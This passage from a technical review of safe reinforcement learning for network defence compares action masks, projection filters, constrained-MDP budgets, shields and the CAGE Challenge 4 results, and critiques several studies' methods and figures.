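
Krasowski and colleagues introduced a version of this mask that works only when the permitted region is a box with the same centre as the full range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to other convex regions with three masks. The ray mask moves each proposed action along a straight line towards the centre of the region. The generator mask has the policy choose coordinates in a box, and a linear formula converts them into a permitted action. The distributional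 mask, the closest equivalent to an ordinary mask, cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the region.

### Balancing load between a company's sites

*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024) applied projection to a software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN), in which a central program decides how a company's sites divide their traffic among long-distance links. The simulated network had a headquarters and three branches, with six traffic flows between them. Each flow could use a 6 Mbit/s private line, a 15 Mbit/s internet connection, or both. Demand followed a noisy daily cycle.

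The agent observed the demand of each flow and chose how to split it. Its reward fell as the average delay and the load on the busiest link rose. The safety constraint was that no link should exceed its capacity. Without that constraint, an agent could reduce the average delay by congesting a link, because the network would then reject some of the traffic.

When a proposed split would overload a link, the filter generated 20,000 variations that moved traffic from busier paths to emptier ones. Of the variations that kept every link within capacity, it executed the one closest to the proposed split. If none did, it chose the one with the lowest peak load, so Dinh and colleagues describe the result as only "quasi-guaranteed" to be safe. They call the filter a control barrier function, but it checks only the load that a split would cause under current demand and does not limit how fast that load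 may approach capacity.

Dinh and colleagues tested the filter with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns only from experience collected by its current policy, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that can reuse experience from older policies.

Without the filter, PPO and DDPG both overloaded links early in training, and DDPG caused another severe overload much later. With the filter and its best search rule, which targeted overloaded flows, PPO caused no overloads during training. In tests, its delay was close to the lowest possible value calculated by a separate optimisation program. DDPG with the filter stayed within capacity in tests, but its delay spiked often when demand was high.

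The filter's measured safety benefit came during training. Once trained, both agents stayed within capacity and achieved near-optimal delays without it. The filter might have helped under unfamiliar traffic, but the tests followed the same daily pattern as the training. DDPG's delay spiked only with the filter, so a filter can reduce performance even when it keeps the network safe.

Finding a safe split took more than 11 seconds on an ordinary processor and less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor. The network can supply new measurements every second, so only the graphics processor is fast enough for live use.

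### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that can move only in a vertical plane. Neither task involves a computer network. Both have known equations of motion, and any disturbances stay within fixed bounds. They calculated a set of safe states for each task and used it for all three methods, so that no method had the advantage of a better definition of safety. They trained five versions of common learning algorithms, ten times each.

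None of the protected agents broke a safety limit. Unprotected agents did during training on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off. Protected agents also earned more reward at the start and learned at least as fast.

On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Replacement also needed fewer interventions than projection. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists, because projection is complicated to implement and rounding errors can leave it without a solution.

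Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone, where a centred box fits the permitted actions poorly. Stolz and colleagues tested masks that fit better. The table gives the average score of trained PPO agents on four tasks. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Permitted share of all actions | No protection | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
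|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

On the drone tasks, the better masks matched replacement, and on the other two tasks they clearly beat it. The gap was largest for the walking robot, probably because most early proposals broke the power limit, so random substitutes made up most of its movements. A nearest or fixed substitute might have done better, but Stolz and colleagues tested only random ones. The unprotected robot scored so low because each violation ended the episode. When the researchers removed the power limit, plain PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask but exceeded the former limit almost all the time.

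The distributional mask scored about as well as the others on the drone tasks. But on the walking robot it took roughly 170 times as long to compute as plain PPO, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that test. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long as plain PPO, replacement 2.5 times and the generator mask 1.6 times.

These rankings are little help in choosing a method for a defender with six separate actions, because an ordinary mask can represent any set of permitted actions exactly. The benchmark is more useful for another choice that every designer of a safety filter has to make.

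### Which action the learner should store

A replacement leaves two actions to record, the one the policy sampled and the one the switch executed. If the agent samples DROP_FLOW, the filter replaces it with RATE_LIMIT, and the result is good, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit.

The argument for storing DROP_FLOW is that policy gradient methods need actions sampled from the policy. The agent can treat the filter as part of the network environment, where choosing DROP_FLOW in this state leads to a rate limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) showed that some basic policy gradient methods make identical updates whether they treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Both updates use the probability of the sampled action. The proof does not cover PPO's limit on the size of updates.

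The drawback is that different proposals can lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the example with two offices, proposals of (0.9, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6) both become (0.8, 0.4), so the agent gets no signal to prefer the one closer to the limit.

Aliasing can favour blocked actions. In the six-action example, proposing RATE_LIMIT, DROP_FLOW or QUARANTINE leads to the same result. If that result is better than average by $A$, the average update raises the three actions' scores by amounts proportional to $0.22A$, $0.37A$ and $0.14A$. DROP_FLOW gains the most because it was already the most likely proposal, even though the switch never executes it. This does no harm while the filter works, but it makes the agent more dangerous if the filter fails. An ordinary mask does not have this effect because it gives blocked actions no gradient.

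The usual remedy is to store the sampled action but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports the best results with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For discrete actions like those of the six-action defender, the substitution cost could replace that distance. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and even a constant penalty helped.

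A penalty changes the reward that training maximises. The best policy need not change, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the substitute itself. But an agent that is still exploring is penalised for every sample that crosses the limit, so it may learn to stay further from the limit than necessary. It can also learn to avoid the blocked action in states where that action is the right one, as Zabounidis and colleagues found for invalid actions.

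The other option is to store RATE_LIMIT and calculate its probability under the policy. The reward and next state resulted from that action, so the record correctly describes the action's effect. This suits off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose.

With PPO, storing the executed action introduces a bias. The switch executes RATE_LIMIT 73 per cent of the time, but the policy gives it a probability of only 22 per cent. If RATE_LIMIT is a bad choice, the updates on average lower its score but leave the scores of DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE unchanged, and the filter keeps replacing both with RATE_LIMIT. The switch will therefore still execute RATE_LIMIT at least 65 per cent of the time, however low its score falls, unless the scores of the admissible alternatives rise.

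For a small set of actions, the training program can remove this bias by adding up the probabilities of all the proposals that lead to RATE_LIMIT. This gives the correct figure of 73 per cent, and a bad result then lowers all three scores, but the three proposals remain indistinguishable. Continuous actions generally have no formula for the total, so Markgraf and colleagues use the probability of the sampled action instead.

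The benchmark results support this account. Storing the executed action helped agents trained with projection but hurt those trained with replacement, clearly so with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the policy was less likely to have chosen the executed action itself. They recommend using the penalty where possible and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods.

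Network studies have not always followed this advice. Dinh and colleagues stored the executed action for both algorithms, and PPO still did well, perhaps because projection kept each executed split close to the one the policy proposed. DDPG did worse even though storing executed actions should suit it, so something else must explain its delays.

Ibrahim and Nordin (2026), in *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, also trained PPO on executed actions, but with a less encouraging result. Their simulated scheduler chose up to four of 30 wireless devices to transmit at once. If some of the chosen devices would interfere with each other, a filter reduced the group to devices that could transmit together. In tests, the filter had to correct 90% to 100% of the scheduler's proposals.

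About 34 per cent of device pairs conflicted, so a random group of four would contain a conflict roughly 92 per cent of the time. The trained agent therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about avoiding conflicts. A version with only this filter served 2,300 to 2,700 packets per episode, out of a maximum of about 4,000. Ibrahim and Nordin did not test other ways of storing actions, so the storage method may not be the cause.

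Some newer methods keep both the action the policy chose and the action that was executed, and use them for different purposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also sends gradients through the filter, which moves the policy towards actions that need less correction. *SafeExplorer* (2026) excludes filtered steps from the policy gradient and uses the probability of the executed action in a separate part of the training objective.

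The choice also affects the critic, the network that estimates future reward. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two options in tests that all used a penalty. One of ten training runs stalled when the critic learned from executed actions and none stalled when it learned from proposed actions, but a difference of one run in ten is weak evidence.

Jamshidi and colleagues also store both the sampled action and its replacement and use the sampled one for PPO's ratio, but their reward has no penalty for a replacement. When the filter changes DROP_FLOW to RATE_LIMIT, the agent therefore has no incentive to propose RATE_LIMIT itself the next time the SDN controller is saturated.

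## Budgets on costly actions over an episode

A safety filter that checks one action at a time can let a defender reimage (wipe and reinstall) hundreds of machines in an episode, whereas a budget limits the total.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

The simplest way to limit an action is to subtract a fixed number of points whenever the agent uses it. The designer must then decide how large the penalty for reimaging a machine should be relative to the penalty for a compromised one. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) criticise such relative penalties as potentially arbitrary. A penalty also gives the designer no direct control over how often the agent uses the action. The agent ignores a penalty that is too low and never uses the action if the penalty is too high.

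A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the limit itself as an input. In the definition that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, every action has one or more costs as well as a reward. If $c_k$ is the cost of kind $k$ and $B_k$ is its budget, the task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_k(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

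where $J_r$ is the expected total reward. If reimaging costs 1 and everything else costs 0, $J_k$ is the average number of reimages per episode. The standard definition also discounts later costs, which suits a budget badly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reimage at step 400 would count for less than 2 per cent of one at the start, so the formula above leaves the discount out.

The usual way to solve this problem is to fold the limits into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

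$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(J_k(\pi)-B_k\big)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ is zero or positive and works as a price per unit of cost. While the multipliers stay fixed, maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\sum_k\lambda_k c_k$. The penalty is therefore still there, but the training program now sets its size. After each batch of episodes it compares the average cost $\hat J_k$ with the budget and adjusts the price, with a step size $\eta$:

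$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_k-B_k)\big)$$

Suppose a defender averages 355.4 reimages per episode against a budget of 50, the multiplier starts at zero, and the step size is 0.01. The update raises the multiplier by $0.01\times(355.4-50)\approx3.05$, so each reimage in the next batch reduces the agent's reward by 3.05 points. If the agent still exceeds the budget, the multiplier rises again. Once the average falls to 15.5, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.345, so undoing the first increase takes about nine updates.

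For small problems with known probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the multiplier method also reaches the optimum under certain conditions, such as convexity. Deep networks do not meet those conditions, so researchers have to measure whether a trained agent stays within its budget.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

A defender that reimages 100 machines in half of its episodes and none in the other half averages 50 per episode, so it satisfies a CMDP with a budget of 50 even though it exceeds that budget half the time. The multiplier does not change, because the average equals the budget. Such mixtures can arise because the best policy for a CMDP sometimes has to randomize to meet its limits exactly.

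Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on a running total from limits that must hold at every moment. For example, a fleet of drones might have an average energy budget, but its drones must never collide. They point out that adding penalty terms to the objective does not guarantee that the second kind of limit will be met.

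A budget for each episode lies between these two cases. The cost builds up over the episode, but a low cost in one episode can't offset going over budget in another. To enforce the budget, the program has to count the cost as the episode runs and stop the agent when the budget runs out. If the policy can also observe the remaining budget, it can learn to save some for later.

### A simulated enterprise network and what its scores measure

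The most detailed test of such budgets in network defence uses the simulator from *CAGE Challenge 4*, a contest that the defence research partnership TTCP ran in 2024. The simulated network belongs to a military base and its contractor. Five learned agents defend it for 500 steps per episode. Four protect one zone each, and the fifth protects the three headquarters zones. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers change between episodes. The attacker starts in the contractor's network, which has no defender, and always keeps a foothold there.

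The agents can examine a machine, set up a decoy service, stop malicious processes (Remove), or reimage a machine (Restore). They can also block or allow traffic between zones, or do nothing. A Restore takes five steps, a Remove takes three, and changing a traffic rule takes one.

The score starts at zero and can only fall. The team loses points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalty for most failures is one to five points, but it is ten for a failed task in an operational zone while that zone's mission is active. A defender can therefore lose points by blocking traffic that users need or taking their machines offline.

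Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the CAGE 4 simulator in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593, while two learned defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, score about −191 and −131. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines and connections. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), it finished fifth in the contest and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. Both defenders are now standard targets for attack research such as Trident.

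The audit found that the team loses one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the contest's reward tables. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalty makes up 41 per cent of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37. When Rice and colleagues ran both on the same episodes, their scores differed by 51 points, about 40 of which came from this penalty. So a better score may reflect fewer Restores rather than better containment of the attacker.

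The simulator also drops any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action, and gives no error. If the dropped order was a Restore, the team still loses points for it. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check, it sent 103 Restores per episode to busy agents and lost about 100 more points. The number of Restore orders can therefore be much higher than the number of machines the defender reimaged.

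Scores also depend on the attacker and on chance. KEEP's score fell to −1,116 against an attacker that concentrated on disruption. Against the standard attacker, 89 per cent of the variation between KEEP's episodes came from its own random choice of actions, and an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about six points. Chance could therefore explain small gaps between defenders, but not gaps of thousands of points.

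### A contract with three budgets

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained defenders for this simulator under three budgets, which Silva collectively calls a safety contract. The five agents share each budget.

| Budget | What uses up one unit | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Any Restore | 50 |
| False positives | A Restore when the agent sees no alert | 10 |
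| Firewall changes | Blocking or allowing traffic between zones | 20 |

Silva describes these limits as stress-test values. A real security team would derive its own limits from its service agreements, its rules for changing firewalls, and its analysts' available time.

The main comparison starts from MAPPO-GAT, a defender made up of five PPO agents. Each agent acts on its own observation, but during training they share a critic that takes all five observations as input. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring machine, condenses the observations. This defender learns from the reward alone.

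The constrained version, C-MAPPO-GAT, adds a multiplier and a separate cost estimate for each budget. PPO normally makes an action more probable in proportion to its advantage over the policy's average choice. The constrained agent subtracts the priced costs from this number:

$$\hat A=\hat A_r-\sum_k\lambda_k\hat A_{c_k}$$

An action that improves the score can still become less probable if it uses too much of a budget. Once a budget runs out, a hard guard also blocks any action that would use more of it.

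The fuller architecture, ACD³-GAT, lets each agent see the remaining budgets and a running summary of the attacker's behaviour. It also has a shield that compares one candidate action of each type. The shield estimates how far a compromise would spread in the two steps after each candidate, adds the priced costs, and replaces the agent's proposal if a candidate of another type ranks higher. Silva set the estimates by hand. For instance, a Restore cuts a machine's estimated risk to 5 per cent of its previous value, and a Remove cuts it to 30 per cent.

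Two details could limit this architecture. When the shield replaces an action, the training program stores the executed action, and Silva acknowledges that this can bias PPO. The objective also includes a term meant to emphasise the worst episodes, but as written it subtracts a tenth of the reward advantage in the worst of every eight episodes, so the agent learns slightly less from that episode.

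### What compliance cost in security

Silva reports these results, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Defender | Mean score | Mean of the worst tenth | Mean Restores | Episodes over the Restore budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Random valid actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple fixed rules | −8,124 | −10,456 | 115.9 | 100% |
| Independent PPO agents | −4,254 | −6,299 | 314.4 | 100% |
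| MAPPO-GAT, reward only | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT, constrained | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT, fuller architecture | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Each of the four learned defenders in the table ran for three sets of 200 episodes. Every agent that learned from reward alone exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, usually by a factor of more than six. The constrained version exceeded it in 2 of 600 episodes, and stayed within it in all 120 test episodes on network layouts it had not trained on. Two further runs of 300 episodes gave nearly the same results, with violation rates of 0.7 per cent for the constrained version and 14.3 per cent for the fuller architecture.

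The constrained defender scored about 3,000 points lower than MAPPO-GAT and 200 points lower than doing nothing. The fuller architecture scored about 1,350 points lower than doing nothing. Silva argues that this loss is necessary because no organisation could deploy a defender that exceeds its budgets in every episode. That is a fair objection to the reward-only agents, but a defender that does nothing also meets all three budgets and scores higher than both constrained defenders.

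Silva also credits the constraints with preventing catastrophic episodes, which the study defines as those with a high average level of alerts. The constrained defender had none, while 3.5 per cent of MAPPO-GAT's episodes were catastrophic. But a defender that did nothing also had none, so this measure gives no evidence that the constrained defender protects the network.

A limit of 50 probably doesn't have to lower the score by 3,000 points. H-MARL Expert, which was trained without a budget, averages 37 Restores and scores −131. It may still exceed 50 in some episodes, and Rice and colleagues did not count its false positives or firewall changes under Silva's definitions. The two studies' scores should still be roughly comparable, because their scores for doing nothing are within 200 points of each other.

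Short training is a likely reason for the difference. Silva's main runs lasted 200 episodes, whereas KEEP's policy stops improving at around 50,000, according to a comment in its training program. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, it averaged −2,210 after 500 episodes and −458 after 2,000. Silva's experiment therefore compares constrained and unconstrained agents before either has learned to defend the network well. Longer training might narrow the gap, but Silva did not test this beyond 300 episodes.

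Bates and colleagues trained defenders in two simulators, one of them an earlier CAGE network, with rewards that depended only on a simple outcome, such as whether any machine was compromised. These agents defended better than agents trained with detailed penalties, and they could use costly actions sparingly without being penalized for them. The method works only if the agent often encounters the rewarded outcome during training. It also sets no upper limit on costly actions, so an operator who needs one would still have to add a budget.

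The Restore counts in the table may overstate how many machines went offline, because they seem to include orders to busy agents, which the simulator drops. A zone has ten machines on average, so about 17 per cent of an agent's valid actions are Restores. Five agents that picked a valid action at random at every step would order about 430 Restores in 500 steps, but only about 180 if they waited for each action to finish. Silva's random defender has a count of 426, close to the first figure.

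This correction probably doesn't change the conclusion about the reward-only agents. An agent can accept an order at least every fifth step, so on average more than 60 of the 314 Restores that the independent PPO agents ordered would have gone ahead, unless the orders fell mostly on busy steps. For a constrained defender, though, counting orders would let dropped Restores use up the budget without cleaning any machine.

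### Firewall changes and false positives

The violation rates in Silva's main comparison cover only the downtime budget, so a rate of 0.3 per cent does not show that the constrained defender stayed within all three budgets. Silva reports compliance rates for the other two in a separate test, which added a second shield to the trained ACD³-GAT policy. This shield used the last eight steps to predict whether an action would lead to a budget violation within the next 100 steps. If the predicted risk for downtime exceeded 5 per cent, the shield chose another action.

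Over 100 episodes, this combination exceeded the downtime budget in 5 per cent of episodes, the false-positive budget in 8 per cent, and the firewall budget in 31 per cent. Its mean score was −7,331, better than the original ACD³-GAT but still worse than doing nothing. On recorded data, the predictor had distinguished almost perfectly between histories that led to exceeding the downtime budget and those that did not, but violations still occurred when it chose the actions itself.

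The firewall result also conflicts with the shield's rules, which reject any change that would exceed the limit. Even if all five agents acted at once after 19 changes, the total would reach only 24, but the average was 105.2. The program Silva tested therefore cannot have enforced the firewall limit as the paper describes it.

Firewall changes may also help explain why some defenders did worse than doing nothing. The simple fixed rules reimage a machine when they detect a malicious process and block traffic when suspicious connections persist. They scored 1,332 points below the idle defender, and the penalty for their 116 Restores accounts for less than a tenth of that gap. They have no rule for reopening a link, so blocked links probably accumulate and stop users from reaching services.

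A firewall budget can cause the same problem. Blocking and allowing traffic both count towards the limit of 20 changes, and the guard forbids both once the budget is used up. If the twentieth change closes a link, no agent can reopen it for the rest of the episode, even if a new phase of the mission requires that connection. Silva did not test how often this happens. Exempting changes that reopen a link from the budget would avoid the problem.

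### A guard that acts after the budget is gone

Before each step, the program calculates what remains of budget $k$:

$$b_k(t)=\max\Big(0,\ B_k-\sum_{\tau<t}c_k(\tau)\Big)$$

The hard guard forbids an action only if it adds to a budget that is already used up. The five agents can exceed a budget because they act at the same time and each checks what was left before the step. After 49 of the 50 allowed Restores, the guard still lets all five agents use Restore, and if they all do, the total reaches 54. The rule would enforce the limit exactly for a single agent that uses one unit at a time.

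The figures for the fuller architecture fit this explanation. Its average of 48.2 Restores is so close to the limit that it probably used nearly the whole budget in most episodes, and many of its violations may be overshoots of one to four. Silva does not report the size of the violations, so this is a guess. Approving the agents' requests one at a time, and updating the remaining budget after each approval, would remove the overshoot.

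The guard can also weaken the training that is meant to make it unnecessary. With the guard on, the cost of an episode cannot exceed 54, so one update can raise the multiplier by at most $0.01\times(54-50)=0.04$. Without the guard, the same formula gave an increase of 3.05. ACD³-GAT updates its multipliers every eight episodes, or 25 times in a run of 200 episodes, so with the guard on, its penalty for a Restore could never rise above one point. An agent trained this way has little reason to reduce its cost, because the guard already keeps it close to the limit.

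This makes it hard to say why the constrained version used only 15.5 Restores. Its multiplier may have discouraged them, but the guard may also have blocked some through the false-positive budget. After ten Restores without a visible alert, the guard blocks every further Restore by an agent that sees no alert. Silva lists separate tests of the multipliers and the guard as future work. The current results show that the combination reduces Restores, but not how much the Lagrangian training contributes.

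The results tables also omit how often the guard or the shield overrode the agents in the main comparison. That number would show whether the agents had learned to stay within the budgets or kept proposing actions that the program had to block.

### Using up the defender's budget

Once the defender has used its last Restore, an attacker can keep control of compromised machines much more easily. The defender can still use Remove, but Silva estimates that it leaves six times as much risk as Restore. Under H-MARL Expert, using Remove on a machine that the attacker fully controls counts as a mistake.

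An overactive defender can use up its Restores without an attacker's help. At MAPPO-GAT's average rate, 50 Restores would last about 70 of the 500 steps. An attacker could make them run out sooner by provoking the defender early with activity that triggers alerts but gains little, then start the real attack once none are left. Timing matters in this simulator because the mission phases follow a fixed order and a failed task in an operational zone is penalized ten times as heavily during that zone's mission. This attack is inferred from the rules, and Silva did not test it.

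Silva tested adaptive attackers by freezing each trained defender's policy and training a learned attacker against it for 20 updates. At the worst point, MAPPO-GAT's score had fallen by 1,147 points, compared with 476 for the constrained version and 541 for the fuller architecture. By the end, MAPPO-GAT was 835 points below its starting score, the constrained version was 8 points below, and the fuller architecture had gained 680.

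Silva takes this as a sign that the constrained defenders are more robust. But the test used only one trained copy of each defender, and a defender that contributes little has less performance to lose. If MAPPO-GAT started near its usual average, it would still have scored about −5,100 at its worst, well above the constrained version's ordinary score. Silva reports how the scores changed but not how quickly the defenders used up their budgets, so the results don't show whether an attacker could deliberately exhaust those budgets.

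The false-positive budget gives little protection against provoked Restores. Silva's formula counts a Restore as a false positive only if the agent sees no alert on any machine in its view. An alert on one machine therefore lets the agent reimage any other without the Restore counting as a false positive. The headquarters agent's view covers three zones and up to 48 machines.

Such alerts are common even without an attack. TTCP gives each action by an ordinary user a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alert. This produces at least one alert in up to a tenth of steps in a zone with ten machines, and in up to a quarter of steps across the three headquarters zones. An attacker can easily add more, because a fast scan has a 75 per cent chance of triggering an alert. The same activity that prompts a Restore can therefore also keep that Restore from being counted as a false positive.

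Silva defends the definition by arguing that an operator would ask whether the evidence available at the time justified the action. That is a reasonable question, but the evidence should concern the machine that the agent reimaged. Even then, alerts overstate defenders' accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that 72 per cent of KEEP's Restores hit a machine that had appeared in an alert since its last cleaning, but the attacker was present on only 46 per cent of the machines it restored.

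Reserving part of the budget for each phase of the mission would limit the damage from early provocation, but it would also leave fewer Restores for a real attack that came early. Silva recommends bringing in a human operator when the budget runs out, who could approve further Restores. This keeps the defence running, but an attacker who can drain the budget could also choose when the operator has to step in.

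## Where the rules of a mask come from

Most of the defenders described so far got their rules from people. An expert helped write the five masking rules for the simulated ship, and Silva chose the budgets and the shield's risk estimates by hand. Designers can also calculate rules from a model of the network, learn them from data, or forecast the effect of each action before allowing it. Some have a language model edit the rules or derive new ones from a defender's past failures. Each method gives a guarantee only under certain assumptions, which an attacker may be able to violate.

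### Solving a game against the traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield before training starts. The designer supplies a safety specification, which describes what must never happen, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. A program combines the two into a game. The environment chooses what happens, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.

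Suppose an SDN controller's backlog must never exceed five requests (the numbers are invented). The controller serves two requests per step, and traffic adds at most two. The agent can choose ALLOW, which adds no requests, or QUARANTINE, which adds two requests now and two more in the next step, when the agent can take no other action. Under the heaviest traffic, ALLOW leaves the backlog unchanged and QUARANTINE raises it by two per step for two steps.

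The backlog can take six safe values, and a quarantine may or may not be half finished, so the game has twelve safe states. The program looks for the winning region, meaning the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the traffic does:

1. Start with all twelve states.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. With a quarantine half finished and a backlog of four or five, heavy traffic pushes the backlog to six or seven, so these two states go.
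3. Repeat with the smaller set until nothing changes. In this example, the second pass removes nothing.

The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to lies in the winning region. It always permits ALLOW. The table shows when it permits QUARANTINE and compares the shield with a simpler one-step lookahead check.

| Backlog now | Highest backlog after one step | Highest backlog after two steps | One-step check | Shield |
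|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Permits | Permits |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Permits | Permits |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Permits | Blocks |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Permits | Blocks |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | Blocks | Blocks |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Blocks | Blocks |

With a backlog of two or three, the one-step check lets the agent start a quarantine that it can't stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same point with a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because another six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The game for the tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

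By construction, the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is correct because every permitted action leads to a winning state, and every winning state has at least one permitted action. To show that it interferes as little as possible, Alshiekh and colleagues take any action it blocks and construct an environment that fits the abstraction, where that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. A vaguer abstraction fits more environments, so the shield computed from it blocks more actions.

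Both proofs assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. In the example, an attacker who could add three requests per step would raise the backlog by one each step, even if the agent always chose ALLOW. If the model included this attacker, the elimination would remove all twelve states and no shield would exist.

It is worse if the designer assumes at most two requests and the attacker sends three. The shield only has to work where the abstraction is right, so the construction counts any event the abstraction rules out as a permanent win for the agent. After such an event, the shield permits every action. A network operator would want an alarm and a cautious fallback action then, and would have to add both separately.

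Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank, but not on a network. The shielded agents never broke the specification and performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

### Setting a limit on risk

A shield that guards against every possible event may leave the agent with very few actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool for computing shields. It can compute shields that block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, like those in the Snake experiment. An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones so the agent can still act.

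In one test, an agent crossed a slippery floor beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent almost always kept it out of the lava, while unshielded agents continued to fall in throughout training.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole episode. An agent that takes an independent 1 per cent risk at each of 20 steps has an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure. The probabilities also have to describe the real traffic. If bursts of three requests are rare in normal operation, a model based on that traffic will assign QUARANTINE a low risk, but an attacker can send such bursts at will. To account for this, TempestPy can treat part of the environment as an adversary and calculate the worst-case risk.

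Either way, somebody has to model the network in a specialised language and write a function that converts the agent's observations into states of that model. The tool also stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. A network of 70 machines, roughly the number defended in CAGE Challenge 4, has about $10^{21}$ states even if each machine can only be healthy or compromised. A shield for such a network would have to cover a small part of it or a heavily simplified version.

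### Rules about what has already happened

In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, the designer writes one formula for each action instead of using the game. The mask permits an action only while its formula is true. The formulas use a temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. Its main operators are "in the previous step" and "since", written $\mathsf{S}$.

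For example, a designer could permit a defender to reimage a machine only if an alert has named that machine since its last cleaning:

$$\varphi_{\text{Restore}}=(\neg\,\text{cleaned})\;\mathsf{S}\;\text{alert}$$

The mask doesn't need to keep a log to check this. It stores one bit, $q$, and updates it at every step:

$$q_t=\text{alert}_t\ \lor\ (\neg\,\text{cleaned}_t\land q_{t-1})$$

An alert sets the bit to true, and it stays true until the machine is cleaned. In general, the memory and the work per step grow in proportion to the length of the formula, regardless of how long the episode has lasted. This rule would have affected KEEP, the learned defender that Rice and colleagues audited, because 28 per cent of its Restores were on machines without such an alert.

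Computing a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification, so the formulas take much less computation. But the designer has to do the planning that solving the game would have done. In the water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues calculate the limit of 93 litres, whereas Varricchione and colleagues write it into their formula for opening the valve. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for any shield, some set of formulas can reproduce it, given the same information, but the designer still has to find that set.

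They guarantee that the agent can learn the best policy the formulas permit and will never take an action whose formula is false. This assumes that the mask has access to every fact in the formulas, that the agent's observed state includes the stored bits, and that at least one action is always permitted.

The last assumption is easy to break. As printed, the tank formulas allow the valve to be open only at 93 litres or less, and allow an open valve to close only after three seconds. If the valve opens at exactly 93 litres and the level rises to 95 within a second, the valve can neither stay open nor close without breaking a rule. Solving the game rules out such dead ends automatically, but someone who writes formulas by hand has to check for them.

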